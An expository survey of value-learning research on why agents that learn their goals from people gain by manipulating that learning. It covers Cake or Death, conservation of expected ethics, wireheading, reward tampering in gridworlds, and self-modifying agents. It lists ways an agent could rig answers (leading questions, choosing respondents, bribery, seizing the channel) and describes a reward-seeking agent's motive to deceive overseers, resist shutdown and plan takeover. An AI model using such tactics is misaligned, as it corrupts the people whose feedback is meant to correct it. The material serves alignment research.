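# Agents that ask what they should value, and the incentive to manipulate the answer

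## What it means for an agent to ask about its own values

Value learning is the study of artificial agents that start out unsure what they should try to achieve and learn it from evidence, usually about what people want. It builds on decision theory, which describes an agent as picking the action it expects to score best. Most decision theory takes the scoring rule as given and deals only with uncertainty about facts, but a value learner is also uncertain about the rule.

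Designers have a practical reason to leave the rule open, since they are bad at writing it down. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a simple rule, the agent finds an unintended way to score well on it, and the designer adds conditions. Learning the rule from people might shorten the cycle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) summarises one standard model of this idea, the assistance game. A person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The robot's sole aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, and the person's behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

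Such a robot normally acts while it is still learning. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the person's feedback then becomes another part of the robot's surroundings that it can influence to raise its score. If some answers lead to goals that are easy to satisfy, the robot has an incentive to get those answers. Manipulation, in this sense, means acting to change which utility function the agent learns because the change makes high utility easier to get. Armstrong (2015) called this problem "motivated value selection" in a paper of that title. Such manipulation requires no malice. When writers say that an agent "wants" an answer, they mean that its calculation ranks the actions leading to that answer highest.

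### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen floor for its owner, Ruth. Its **actions** are looking closely at the dirt, sweeping and mopping, and its battery lasts for one cleaning job. After each action, its camera returns a picture, which is the robot's **observation**. A **history** is the full sequence of actions and observations, such as "looked, saw a stain, mopped, saw a clean floor". A **policy** is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, such as "look first, then sweep if the dirt is crumbs and mop if it is a stain".

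The **environment** is whatever determines how things would respond to every possible course of action, including the ones the robot never takes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as a function that gives the probability of each sequence of incoming signals for each sequence of actions. Suppose the dirt is loose crumbs with probability 0.8 and a dried stain with probability 0.2. These are two possible environments, because sweeping removes crumbs but not stains, while mopping removes both. A **world** is one complete course of events as it actually happens. If the robot mops without looking and the floor comes clean, those events are part of the world, but they don't show which environment the robot was in, because mopping would have worked in either.

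A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome. The robot's function gives 10 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, minus 3 if the robot mops, because mopping leaves the floor wet. **Expected utility** is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. For a policy π, it is the sum of P(h | π) × u(h) over all histories h, where P(h | π) is the chance that the policy leads to history h and u(h) is the utility of that history. Sweeping straight away has a 0.8 chance of cleaning the floor, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Mopping straight away is certain to clean the floor, but its expected utility is only 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot chooses sweeping over mopping.

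### Three things called asking

The sentence "the agent asks whether this would be good" can describe three different events, and the agent could interfere with a different thing in each.

When a robot asks about its own values, it may be running its own utility function on an imagined future. For example, it pictures a mopped floor, feeds the picture into the function and gets 7, without consulting anyone else. The robot cannot change the function during this calculation, because it acts only afterward, but it can change the copy that later calculations will use. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, by typing a command instead of a move. They conclude that the ability to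 make such changes is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

Asking may instead mean reading a **reward signal**, a number that arrives from outside as part of the observation. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, gives the example of an agent that receives reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. A capable enough agent could serve Bob's goals, but it could also threaten him, deceive him or get someone else to press the button. If a small box computes the reward, the agent could reprogram the box. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks on the program that turns information into reward, including any human feedback that trains it, from attacks on the information the program receives. Ruth's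 robot could rewrite the software of a dirt sensor, or it could slide a clean tile under the sensor. Both are **wireheading**, which means raising the measured reward by interfering with how it is produced instead of doing the job.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows that few assumptions are needed for interference to be an agent's best option. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, some interfering action is always available and produces a reward of 1, and honest work produces at most r, with r below 1. The interfering action is then worth at least 1 − r more to the agent than any honest one, however much or little the agent cares about the future. Africa and Ting also trained two small language models under conditions where a model's grade for its own work was its reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while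 its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 when outside scoring set the reward. Because the experiment gave the models control of their reward, it is evidence about the incentive but provides little evidence about whether a model could gain that control on its own.

Finally, asking may mean putting a question to a **respondent**, a real or simulated person, and using the answer to work out which utility function is right. An agent that spreads probability over several utility functions and updates it on evidence like this is a **value learner**. Dewey proposed a design for one in 2011, and *Value learners & wireheading* explains it with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone should fly to the customer's home if the customer is at home and to the office otherwise, so learning where the customer is tells it which utility function to use. In symbols, the agent picks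 the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_u P(u | h) × u(h).

The action appears in this formula only once, in the probability of each history. But the history then determines how much weight each utility function gets, so the agent's choice of action also influences which utility function it is judged by. This is harmless for the drone as long as it can discover the customer's location but not change it. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* changes a similar delivery problem so that the trip to the office takes more energy, and home delivery counts as correct if the human says "home delivery" when asked. The robot will then force the human to say "home delivery" if it can.

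Besides using force, the crudest option, an agent can skip the question, word it to suit itself, or pick whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will settle on a career by asking one parent. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 to a child who adopts it as a goal, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who adopts that goal instead. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer. They call a learning process **riggable** if its expected result depends on what the agent does. If instead the parents agree on a career but the child doesn't know which, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already settled. That process is **uninfluenceable**, meaning that the correct goal depends only on the environment, so the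 child can discover it but not change it.

Agents can use the same physical event to ask about their values in different ways. When Ruth presses a thumbs-up button, one robot may treat the press as a reward to collect and another as evidence of what Ruth likes. The first robot gains by pressing the button itself, but the second learns nothing about Ruth by doing so, provided its model of the button allows that someone other than Ruth may have pressed it.

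### What a utility function looks at

So far "clean floor" has stood for an outcome, but we have not said what the utility function takes as its input. The choice of input matters a good deal. Suppose the robot has a photograph of a spotless floor and some tape.

If the function scores observations, success is a picture of a clean floor. Taping the photograph over the lens earns the full 10, with no need to mop. (The delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes, is the general version of this trick.)

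If the function scores whole histories, it can give a 0 to a history in which the robot reached for the tape. Everitt, Filan and colleagues count this as the main advantage of utility functions over reward, which in their framework is the special case where utility equals the last reward received. But somebody has to write a function that recognises every such trick. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that a suitable function over histories exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function assigns utility only while the agent follows that policy. They add that this is not much use, because a designer who could write down the policy would do better to program it in directly.

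A utility function can also score states in the agent's model of its environment. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but judges to be reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Similarly, an agent can infer a model from its history and compute utility from the model's internal states, weighting each by its probability. After the taping, the robot's model might put the chance of a clean floor at 0.05, which makes the photograph worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Mathematically this is still a function of histories, since the robot builds the model out of its history, but the designer now has to describe a clean floor instead of listing tricks with tape. Hibbard acknowledges that the designer writes this description before the agent has learned its model, so the description may match nothing in it.

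The most inclusive input is a complete world. Success can then depend on dirt under the fridge that no camera will record, or on whether Ruth slips on the wet floor after the robot has shut down. The robot can't access these facts directly, so it has to average over the worlds it thinks possible.

A world also includes the questions the robot asks, so the difference between a world and an environment matters here. Suppose the right goal is whatever Ruth says it is. If nobody asks her, the world contains no answer, but the environment still determines what she would say if the robot asked. *Cake, or death!*, a post about an agent that can gain by not asking, uses "world" to mean what actually happens. A commenter replied that he thought of a possible world as specifying what would happen under each available strategy, and that the problem seems to go away on this reading.

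### Learning a fact and learning a value

Suppose a cleaning robot thinks the dirt on a floor is crumbs with probability 0.8 and a stain with probability 0.2. If it looks first, and looking is free, it will sweep crumbs for 10 or mop a stain for 7, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, against 8 for sweeping blind. This follows from a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) restates it as the claim that free information cannot lower expected utility, provided that the agent's choice of action does not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The argument works because the 8 and the 9.4 both score a clean floor on the same scale, and looking at a stain does not make the robot care less about stains.

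A question about values, unlike one about crumbs, can change the scale the robot uses to score outcomes. Suppose the robot's goal is a clean floor, and Ruth may tell it that she really wants quiet. If she doesn't, it cleans the floor and scores 8. If she does, it stands still, which scores 10 for quiet but 0 for a clean floor. If the robot judges the conversation by its current goal, hearing "quiet" lowers its score from 8 to 0, so it does better not to ask. If it judges by the goal it will have afterwards, hearing "quiet" raises its score from 8 to 10, so it does well to talk Ruth into saying so. In both cases, the robot gives no weight to what Ruth wants.

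Reflecting on values can still be rational. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem in which an agent examines one of its best options more closely and finds that it comes in better and worse versions. Suppose the agent values "tidy the table" at 5. On reflection, it sees that this could mean clearing the dishes, worth 8, or clearing away a child's drawings, worth 2, each equally likely. Before reflecting, it would have accepted the average, but now it can choose to clear the dishes. The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after reflecting. That is plausible for someone working out what an existing commitment implies, which is the case London and Mohseni have in mind. The assumption fails for an agent that can steer the result, because the valuation it expects then depends on how it steers.

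### Five families of proposals

Researchers have tried to remove the incentive to steer in five main ways.

- **Present utility function.** The agent scores every imagined future with the function it has now, so that a future self with an easier goal earns no credit for meeting it.
- **Modelled world.** Utility depends on the state of affairs that the agent infers, which makes a doctored observation worth little to an agent that knows who doctored it.
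- **Answers as evidence.** The agent treats what people tell it as a clue to something that was settled before it asked, like the verdict of two parents who already agree.
- **Counterfactuals and indifference.** The agent either pursues the goal it would have learned had it followed some fixed, harmless policy, or, as in *Proper value learning through indifference*, receives compensation in utility for any change of values, so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose by one.
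- **No search against an evaluator.** Some researchers reject the assumption, which *What is ambitious value learning?* adopts without defending it, that the system should maximise an explicit utility function, and they look for designs that do not hunt for whichever plan an evaluator (any function, model or person that scores plans) would rate highest.

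## How a value learner can gain by not asking

A value learner has to judge its plans by values it does not hold yet. For example, suppose the sandwich drone is evenly split between "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the office", and it can look up the customer's location for a small fee. By its present values, both addresses are equally good, so it gains nothing by paying for the lookup. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the lookup only makes sense if the drone scores each possible future with the utility function it will have in that future.

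*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes a general design for value learners as an alternative to reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises a reward signal has a goal that does not match human goals. A value learner can learn and pursue any utility function, as long as its designer specifies what counts as evidence about that function.

According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately make a utility function more probable if its probabilities are well-behaved. But a designer who counts people's answers as evidence can easily end up with badly behaved probabilities, because the agent can affect what people answer. The post suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and working out whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility. If it would, the design has a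 problem, even if the agent's only job is to flag pictures.

### Armstrong's formula

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies an agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w).

This formula has the same form as the one for Dewey's value learner, with worlds w in place of histories. Here e is the evidence the agent has already seen, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. The formula weights each score u(w) by P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct if w is the actual world.

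"Correct" means correct by the learning rule the designer installed. Armstrong takes no stand on whether any morality is true in a deeper sense. In an example from *Cake, or death!*, the rule makes the agent 99% certain that "murder is bad" is correct in a world where every programmer it asks condemns murder. The weights can stay strictly between 0 and 1 even in a world where the agent has collected all the moral evidence there is. All of the value learning happens in these weights, and Armstrong's examples show that a designer can easily get them wrong.

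### Cake or Death

The main example takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is split 50–50 between a utility function that gives 1 for each cake it bakes and another that gives 1 for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which function is right, without penalty, and it will then fully adopt the answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because under its mixed values three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake is worth only 0.5.

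That makes three possible worlds. The naive way to score them is to replace P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given only what the agent knows when it chooses. This fixes both weights at 0.5 in every world.

| World | What the agent then does | Naive score | Score by Armstrong's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
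| Asks, hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Doesn't ask | Causes three deaths | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The agent thinks both answers are equally likely, so by the naive scores asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Silence is worth 1.5, so the agent stays silent. The drone that won't do the lookup has the same fault. After hearing "cake", the agent will value its cake at 1, but while planning it values that cake at only 0.5, because it judges a future act by its present values. Armstrong thinks designers can easily make this mistake without noticing, and he says Dewey's paper mixes the two ways of writing the weights.

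With the weights from Armstrong's formula, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 against 1.5 for silence, so the agent asks.

### Foreseeing the answer

Now suppose the only change is that the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake" if asked. Asking is then certain to lead to one cake, worth 1. Not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, because the learning rule leaves the agent's values at 50–50 in any world where it never hears an answer. So the agent doesn't ask and kills three people, even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake". Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version of the problem.

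In a reply to a reader, he once compared it to a child who knows that their mother would forbid taking a cookie. For this child, taking the cookie becomes wrong only when she says so, so the child eats it without asking.

The same flaw can make an agent far too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and hearing nothing would be worth 1.5, so it would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". Armstrong warns that it could give up things that matter a great deal to people.

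Dewey's design also fails the magic-button test under such a rule. In the earlier example, the agent can cause three deaths and doesn't know what the programmer will say, and an honest question is worth 2 to it. If it first presses a button that makes the programmer say "death", and then asks, it gets 3 for certain.

An agent with a good model of its respondents would not need a button, and Armstrong lists more ordinary methods. Besides choosing whom to ask, the agent could wait until a respondent is tired or unusually alert. It could use a word that is ambiguous or that the respondent understands differently. It could also ask leading questions. For example, Ruth's robot might ask whether she would like the floor mopped tomorrow or on Friday, leaving out today.

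An agent could also influence the answer through its choice of hypothetical case. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to diverting a train onto one person with a lever than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple examples could present whichever case produces the example it needs. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. With most of the milder methods, the respondent still answers sincerely, so a check for sincerity would not detect the manipulation. Some questions may also create a preference that the respondent did not have before.

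### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy starts from a fact about ordinary beliefs. Suppose an agent gives some hypothesis h the probability P(h), and it is about to make an observation that will come out either as o or as not-o. If it updates by Bayes's rule, the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h).

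The agent may expect to change its mind, but it can't expect to change it in a particular direction. People call this conservation of expected evidence, and it is closely related to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle (1984), roughly that an agent who knows what its future probabilities will be should have those probabilities now.

Armstrong asks for the same thing in the case of values. For every utility function u and every action a,

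E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)),

where E means the expected value. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent's values may move a long way, but no action, including doing nothing, may change where the agent expects them to end up. London and Mohseni's assumption about reflection is a close relative, although London and Mohseni apply it to the agent's valuation of an option and Armstrong applies it to the probability that a utility function is correct.

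An agent that doesn't know what the programmer will say meets the condition. Asking moves the probability that cake is correct to 0 or 1, which average to the original 0.5. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" violates the condition, because asking raises the probability to 1 and not asking leaves it at 0.5. To fix this, the designer has to write a learning rule under which the agent values cake as soon as it knows the programmer would say "cake". Three deaths are then worth 0 to the agent, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks. Its utility is 1 either way, and it gains nothing by not asking.

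The condition also removes the incentive to press the button. Pressing it must not change the expected weight on death, so the rule has to ignore what a rewritten programmer says. An agent that presses the button therefore stays at 50–50 and gets 1.5, less than the 2 it gets from an honest question.

For evidence, Bayes's rule alone guarantees the corresponding law. For values, the designer has to choose weights that obey the law, which is hard when there are several respondents. In one later variant of Cake or Death, the agent can ask Happy Harry, who will say "cake", or Gory Gertrude, who will say "death". If the agent treats either answer as final, asking Harry gives cake an expected weight of 1 and asking Gertrude gives it 0. No starting probability can equal both, so the law is broken. The designer might instead weight answers by how common each view is, which favours cake because there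 are 100 Harrys and one Gertrude. But the agent also incubates the next 1,000 people and can choose how many of them will be Gertrudes, so it can change which view is more common.

Rules that look careful can also violate the condition. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent facing two guards, one of whom always lies. Under one rule, the agent works out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer once it is sure. If it is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and expects him to say "cake", but would find death easier to achieve, it can leave before it becomes sure and so avoid accepting his answer. Under another rule, the agent immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the answer. This is a proper learning process by the post's standard, although half the time the answer comes from the liar. So conservation of expected ethics can remove the motive to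 steer the answer without ensuring that the agent learns good values.

### When a fact and a value arrive together

Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the condition and still goes wrong. The agent can now make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it has to act. With its values at 50–50, it plans to make three of whichever is easier, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

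Suppose a reliable source then tells the agent that the moral option is the hard one. If the agent later learns that cake is easy, it will conclude that death is moral and cause one death. If it learns that death is easy, it will bake one cake. Its expected utility has fallen from 1.5 to 1. The probabilities that cake is correct and that death is correct are both still 0.5, because the message favors neither. But the message has changed the connection between values and facts, so the probability that cake is correct, given that cake is easy, has fallen from 0.5 to 0. An agent that expects this message therefore has a reason to avoid hearing it, even though conservation of expected ethics is satisfied.

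Armstrong used different numbers when he first presented the mixed case online. The agent had one attempt at one task, with certain success at the easy task and a 10% chance at the hard one. Not knowing which was which, it expected 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. After hearing that the moral task was the hard one, it could expect at most 0.1.

Several readers doubted that this was a new problem. One compared it with ordinary bad news. If an action might be worth 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person reveals that it is worth 0.1, a rational agent does not wish it had killed that person. Another thought that mixing facts with values only added confusion, since the real problem was that the agent could profit by changing what its programmer told it to value. A third argued that if the agent confidently predicts a scolding, the prediction is already moral evidence. Armstrong replied that a value learner's utility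 function changes with what it hears, so conservation for mixed statements holds only if the designer builds it in. He used the cookie example to argue that, for such an agent, knowing what someone would say is not the same as hearing it.

The readers are right about an agent that doesn't know which message is coming. It gets 1 if it hears that the moral option is the hard one and 3 if it hears that the moral option is the easy one. The average is 2, which is better than 1.5, so it should want to listen. The problem arises when the agent knows which message is coming but doesn't take it into account until it arrives, as in the cookie problem. The mixed case still matters to a designer, who could check the weight on each utility function separately and find nothing wrong.

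Armstrong's answer is to apply the condition under every supposition about the facts. For every fact h, as well as every u and a,

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

Let h be "death is easy". If the agent knows that asking would make the moral option the hard one, then asking gives death a weight of 0 given h. The conditional form requires the same weight if the agent stays silent. The agent therefore makes one unit of the hard option whether or not it hears the message, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

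Each repair addresses a different version of the problem. Scoring future acts by future values stops the naive agent from staying silent. Conservation alone would not, because that agent expected weights of 0.5 whether or not it asked. The unconditional law blocks the sophisticated version, but blocking the mixed one requires the conditional form. In the later vocabulary of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the sophisticated version involves rigging and the mixed version involves influence without bias, which is why later work also requires learning to be uninfluenceable.

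Armstrong concludes that an agent that meets the conditional law, and scores its future acts by its future values, will never avoid learning something when learning is free. But it will seek out its values only when knowing them would improve its decisions. A designer who wants a young system to be more curious might give it a bonus for learning values. Armstrong points out that the agent would then avoid anyone likely to make it unlearn what it had learned.

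### Whether anyone can build such an agent

Armstrong said he did not know how to design one. He suggested starting with rough probabilities for values and facts and adjusting them until the equalities hold, but he could not say whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would disrupt the method. He also suspected that the conditional form might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to restrict the facts h it covers.

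A bribe shows one reason to restrict which events the condition covers. Let h be "the programmer says cake". The answer should count in favour of cake if the agent asked honestly, but should carry no weight if the agent paid the programmer to give it. Read literally, the conditional form requires the same weight on cake in both cases. The earlier online version avoided this by covering only events that the agent's actions do not affect. Armstrong felt that this was sufficient, but added that he had felt the same about the simpler condition, so his intuition was probably not reliable. His paper then moves to another kind of agent that receives compensation in utility when its values change.

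Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave a partial answer a year later in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes one action, receives one reward, and treats the reward as evidence about a hidden true utility function. They prove that, without further restrictions, the agent values every action exactly as a plain reward maximiser would, so it will tamper with its sensor if it can. They therefore allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe matches its prediction of the reward the state deserves, averaged over the utility functions it thinks possible.

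Suppose a chess agent thinks a position is equally likely to be a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth −1. If it leaves its sensor alone, it also predicts rewards of 1 and −1 with equal probability. If it rigs the sensor to show 1, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty but still gives the position only a 0.5 probability of being a win. Because these predictions differ, the agent may not rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action respects conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from what it observes, which they compare to learning that there is milk by seeing it in the fridge, not by deciding to look.

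This restriction alone would not fix the agent that foresees "cake". Asking shifts that agent's expected values from 0.5 to 1, so the restriction would forbid asking and still allow it to cause three deaths. Everitt and Hutter rule this case out by also assuming that the two predictions agree whenever the signal is uncorrupted. An agent that is certain an honest programmer will say "cake" must then already be certain that cake is right. The designer has to supply starting probabilities that make this true, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do so robustly.

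Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, answered Armstrong by changing the model. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings and has to infer it from observations. In their version of Cake or Death, the correct utility function is part of the hidden state, and asking reveals that state without changing it. Baking at once is worth 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2, so the agent asks. An agent that foresaw the answer "cake" would already know that the hidden state was "cake", so killing would be worth 0 to it whether or not it asked. Abel and colleagues conclude that such an agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the companion's reply always matches the hidden state.

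Such an agent can still decline to ask if the penalty for asking is too high. In a second example, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. A long, safer route is worth 5.7 either way. A short route through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 otherwise. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5. If later rewards are not discounted, asking is the best choice only when the robot puts the chance that the owner cares more about the object between 62.5% and about 97%. Abel and colleagues say that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but if it thinks both preferences equally likely, asking is worth −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5) / 2 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking.

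Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to treating the asking policy as evidence that the agent has learned to be moral. The agent asks because asking maximises its expected reward, and they regard the policy's match with morality as incidental. Abel and colleagues see an advantage in having the agent weigh the penalty for seeking information, since this would keep it from performing horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. But in Cake or Death, asking without a penalty gives an expected reward only 0.5 higher than killing at once, so if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.5, the agent kills three people without asking.

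## Judging imagined futures with the present utility function

One of the oldest ways to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate the answer is to have it score each imagined future with its current utility function, even if that function will have changed by the time the future arrives.

### Running the function instead of predicting its output

Suppose Ruth's kitchen robot can edit the program that scores it. The program gives 10 points for a clean floor and subtracts 3 for mopping. The robot can mop, or it can edit the program to return 1,000 for any floor and then stand still. If the robot predicts the score the program will return, it expects 7 from mopping and 1,000 from the edit. If it instead uses the current program to score both imagined outcomes, it gets 7 for mopping and 0 for the edit, because the unmopped floor is still dirty.

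A robot that runs the program is an **observation-utility agent**, a design Dewey described in *Learning What to Value*. It picks the action with the highest expected utility under its current utility function. The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects Dewey's premise that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is reward.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why the difference could matter a great deal. An agent that seeks reward does best by overwriting the memory location that holds it, if it can. It also needs the high reward to continue, so it has a reason to stop people from undoing the change or switching the agent off. If it expects them to notice, it should wait until it has a workable plan for taking over. The prospect of tampering later therefore gives it a motive to deceive people now. An observation-utility agent lacks this motive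 if its utility function scores the floor and not the number in memory, because it gains nothing by changing that number.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prefer to remove the agent's reason for breaking into the file, because they don't expect isolation or encryption to keep out a sufficiently capable agent.

The idea is older than Dewey's paper. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, knowledge of the environment and utility function. It searches for a proof that switching to some new program would yield more expected utility than leaving the code as it is, and it switches only if it finds one. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so a switch that passes this test also beats waiting for a better one. The machine may replace its utility function,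 but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one.

This rule doesn't help if the present utility function rewards the wrong thing. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the expected sum of the rewards the machine receives as input. He points out that in some environments such a machine would do best by becoming dumb. If the task is to activate its own pleasure centre forever, as quickly as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, because the deletion increases expected utility under its present utility function.

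In the 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter apply the idea to reinforcement learning by giving the planner **query access** to the reward function, meaning it can run the current function on any state it imagines. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. Let R(s; θ) be the reward for state s when the function has settings θ. An ordinary agent adds up R(s_t; θ_t), using whatever settings will be in place at each future time t, whereas an agent using this method at time k adds up R(s_t; θ_k), using the settings in place when it chooses.

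An agent that plans with a model of its environment doesn't automatically meet this requirement. Many such agents also learn to predict the reward signal from past rewards, and these predictions can look much the same as the reward function's output. But if the agent accidentally tampers with its reward a few times, a good predictor will learn that tampering leads to high reward. By contrast, there is no reason to expect the present function to score tampering highly. If the reward comes from people's feedback, the designer can let the planner query the reward model learned from that feedback so far.

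### Three ways to value a rewritten future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied what an agent will do if it can rewrite itself at every step. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. Real agents would have fewer chances to modify themselves, so it would be reassuring if even this agent left its goals alone.

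Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent gives less weight to later steps by multiplying the utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present function, and predicts the future as if its present policy will choose all later actions, whatever rewriting it does now.
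- A **realistic** agent also uses its present function, but it predicts what its rewritten self will actually do.

Suppose the chess agent can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let good play earn an average of 0.3 per step and careless play 0.05. A constant utility of x per step is worth x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x in total, so good play is worth 3 and careless play 0.5. The agents value their options as follows, counting from the step after the command.

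| Agent | Leave the function alone | Make it always return 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.5 |

The realistic agent refuses because its rewritten self would get 1 for any move and would have no reason to play well.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each row. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ), by adopting a utility function that returns 1 for everything. In the worst case it becomes what they call a survival agent, which tries only to stay in operation so that it keeps receiving its score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, so it might damage its own circuitry by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only rewrite itself into policies that also act optimally by its original utility function.

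The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so if a successor policy would act badly after any of them, its expected utility is lower, as measured by the original utility function. An optimal agent therefore won't choose that successor, and the same reasoning applies to the successor it does choose. Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The later theorem covers every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

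This is the strongest formal argument for judging the future with the present utility function. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

The theorem's guarantee is limited, though. Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological" on that measure. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations. If the chess agent's utility is the last reward it received, it will refuse to change that function, but it may still hack the chess program to report wins. Ring and Orseau modelled this danger with the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

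### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a small gridworld to show how these designs differ. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives a reward of

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The user intends d to be +1 and r to be −1, but the agent starts with these values reversed, so it earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. Each number has its own tile on the grid, and the agent flips the number's sign by stepping on the tile. If the agent steps on another tile, which represents the user, both numbers change to their intended values.

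A standard reward learner maximises the reward it will observe. It sets both numbers to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

The realistic agent scores every plan with the faulty function it started with. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. Collecting only the rocks scores 2, and adding the diamond lowers the score to 1, so the agent has no reason to change d. But if it visits the user, its future self will collect the diamond instead, which scores −1. It therefore avoids the user and collects the rocks.

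The third agent, like the ignorant agent of 2016, ignores how goal changes affect its later behaviour. It also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user. It crosses the user's tile on its way, which corrects its reward function, and then gathers diamonds as intended.

With one diamond and two rocks, the reward per step after each agent has finished collecting is as follows.

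| Agent | Reward it observes | Score by its starting function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Realistic | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores goal changes | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In this example, the realistic agent never tampers with its reward function but serves the user worse than the agent that does. The agent that ignores goal changes serves the user best, partly because of the grid's layout. Everitt and Hutter acknowledged in 2019 that this agent would also walk over the tiles for d and r if they lay on its shortest path, even though this could reverse its goal.

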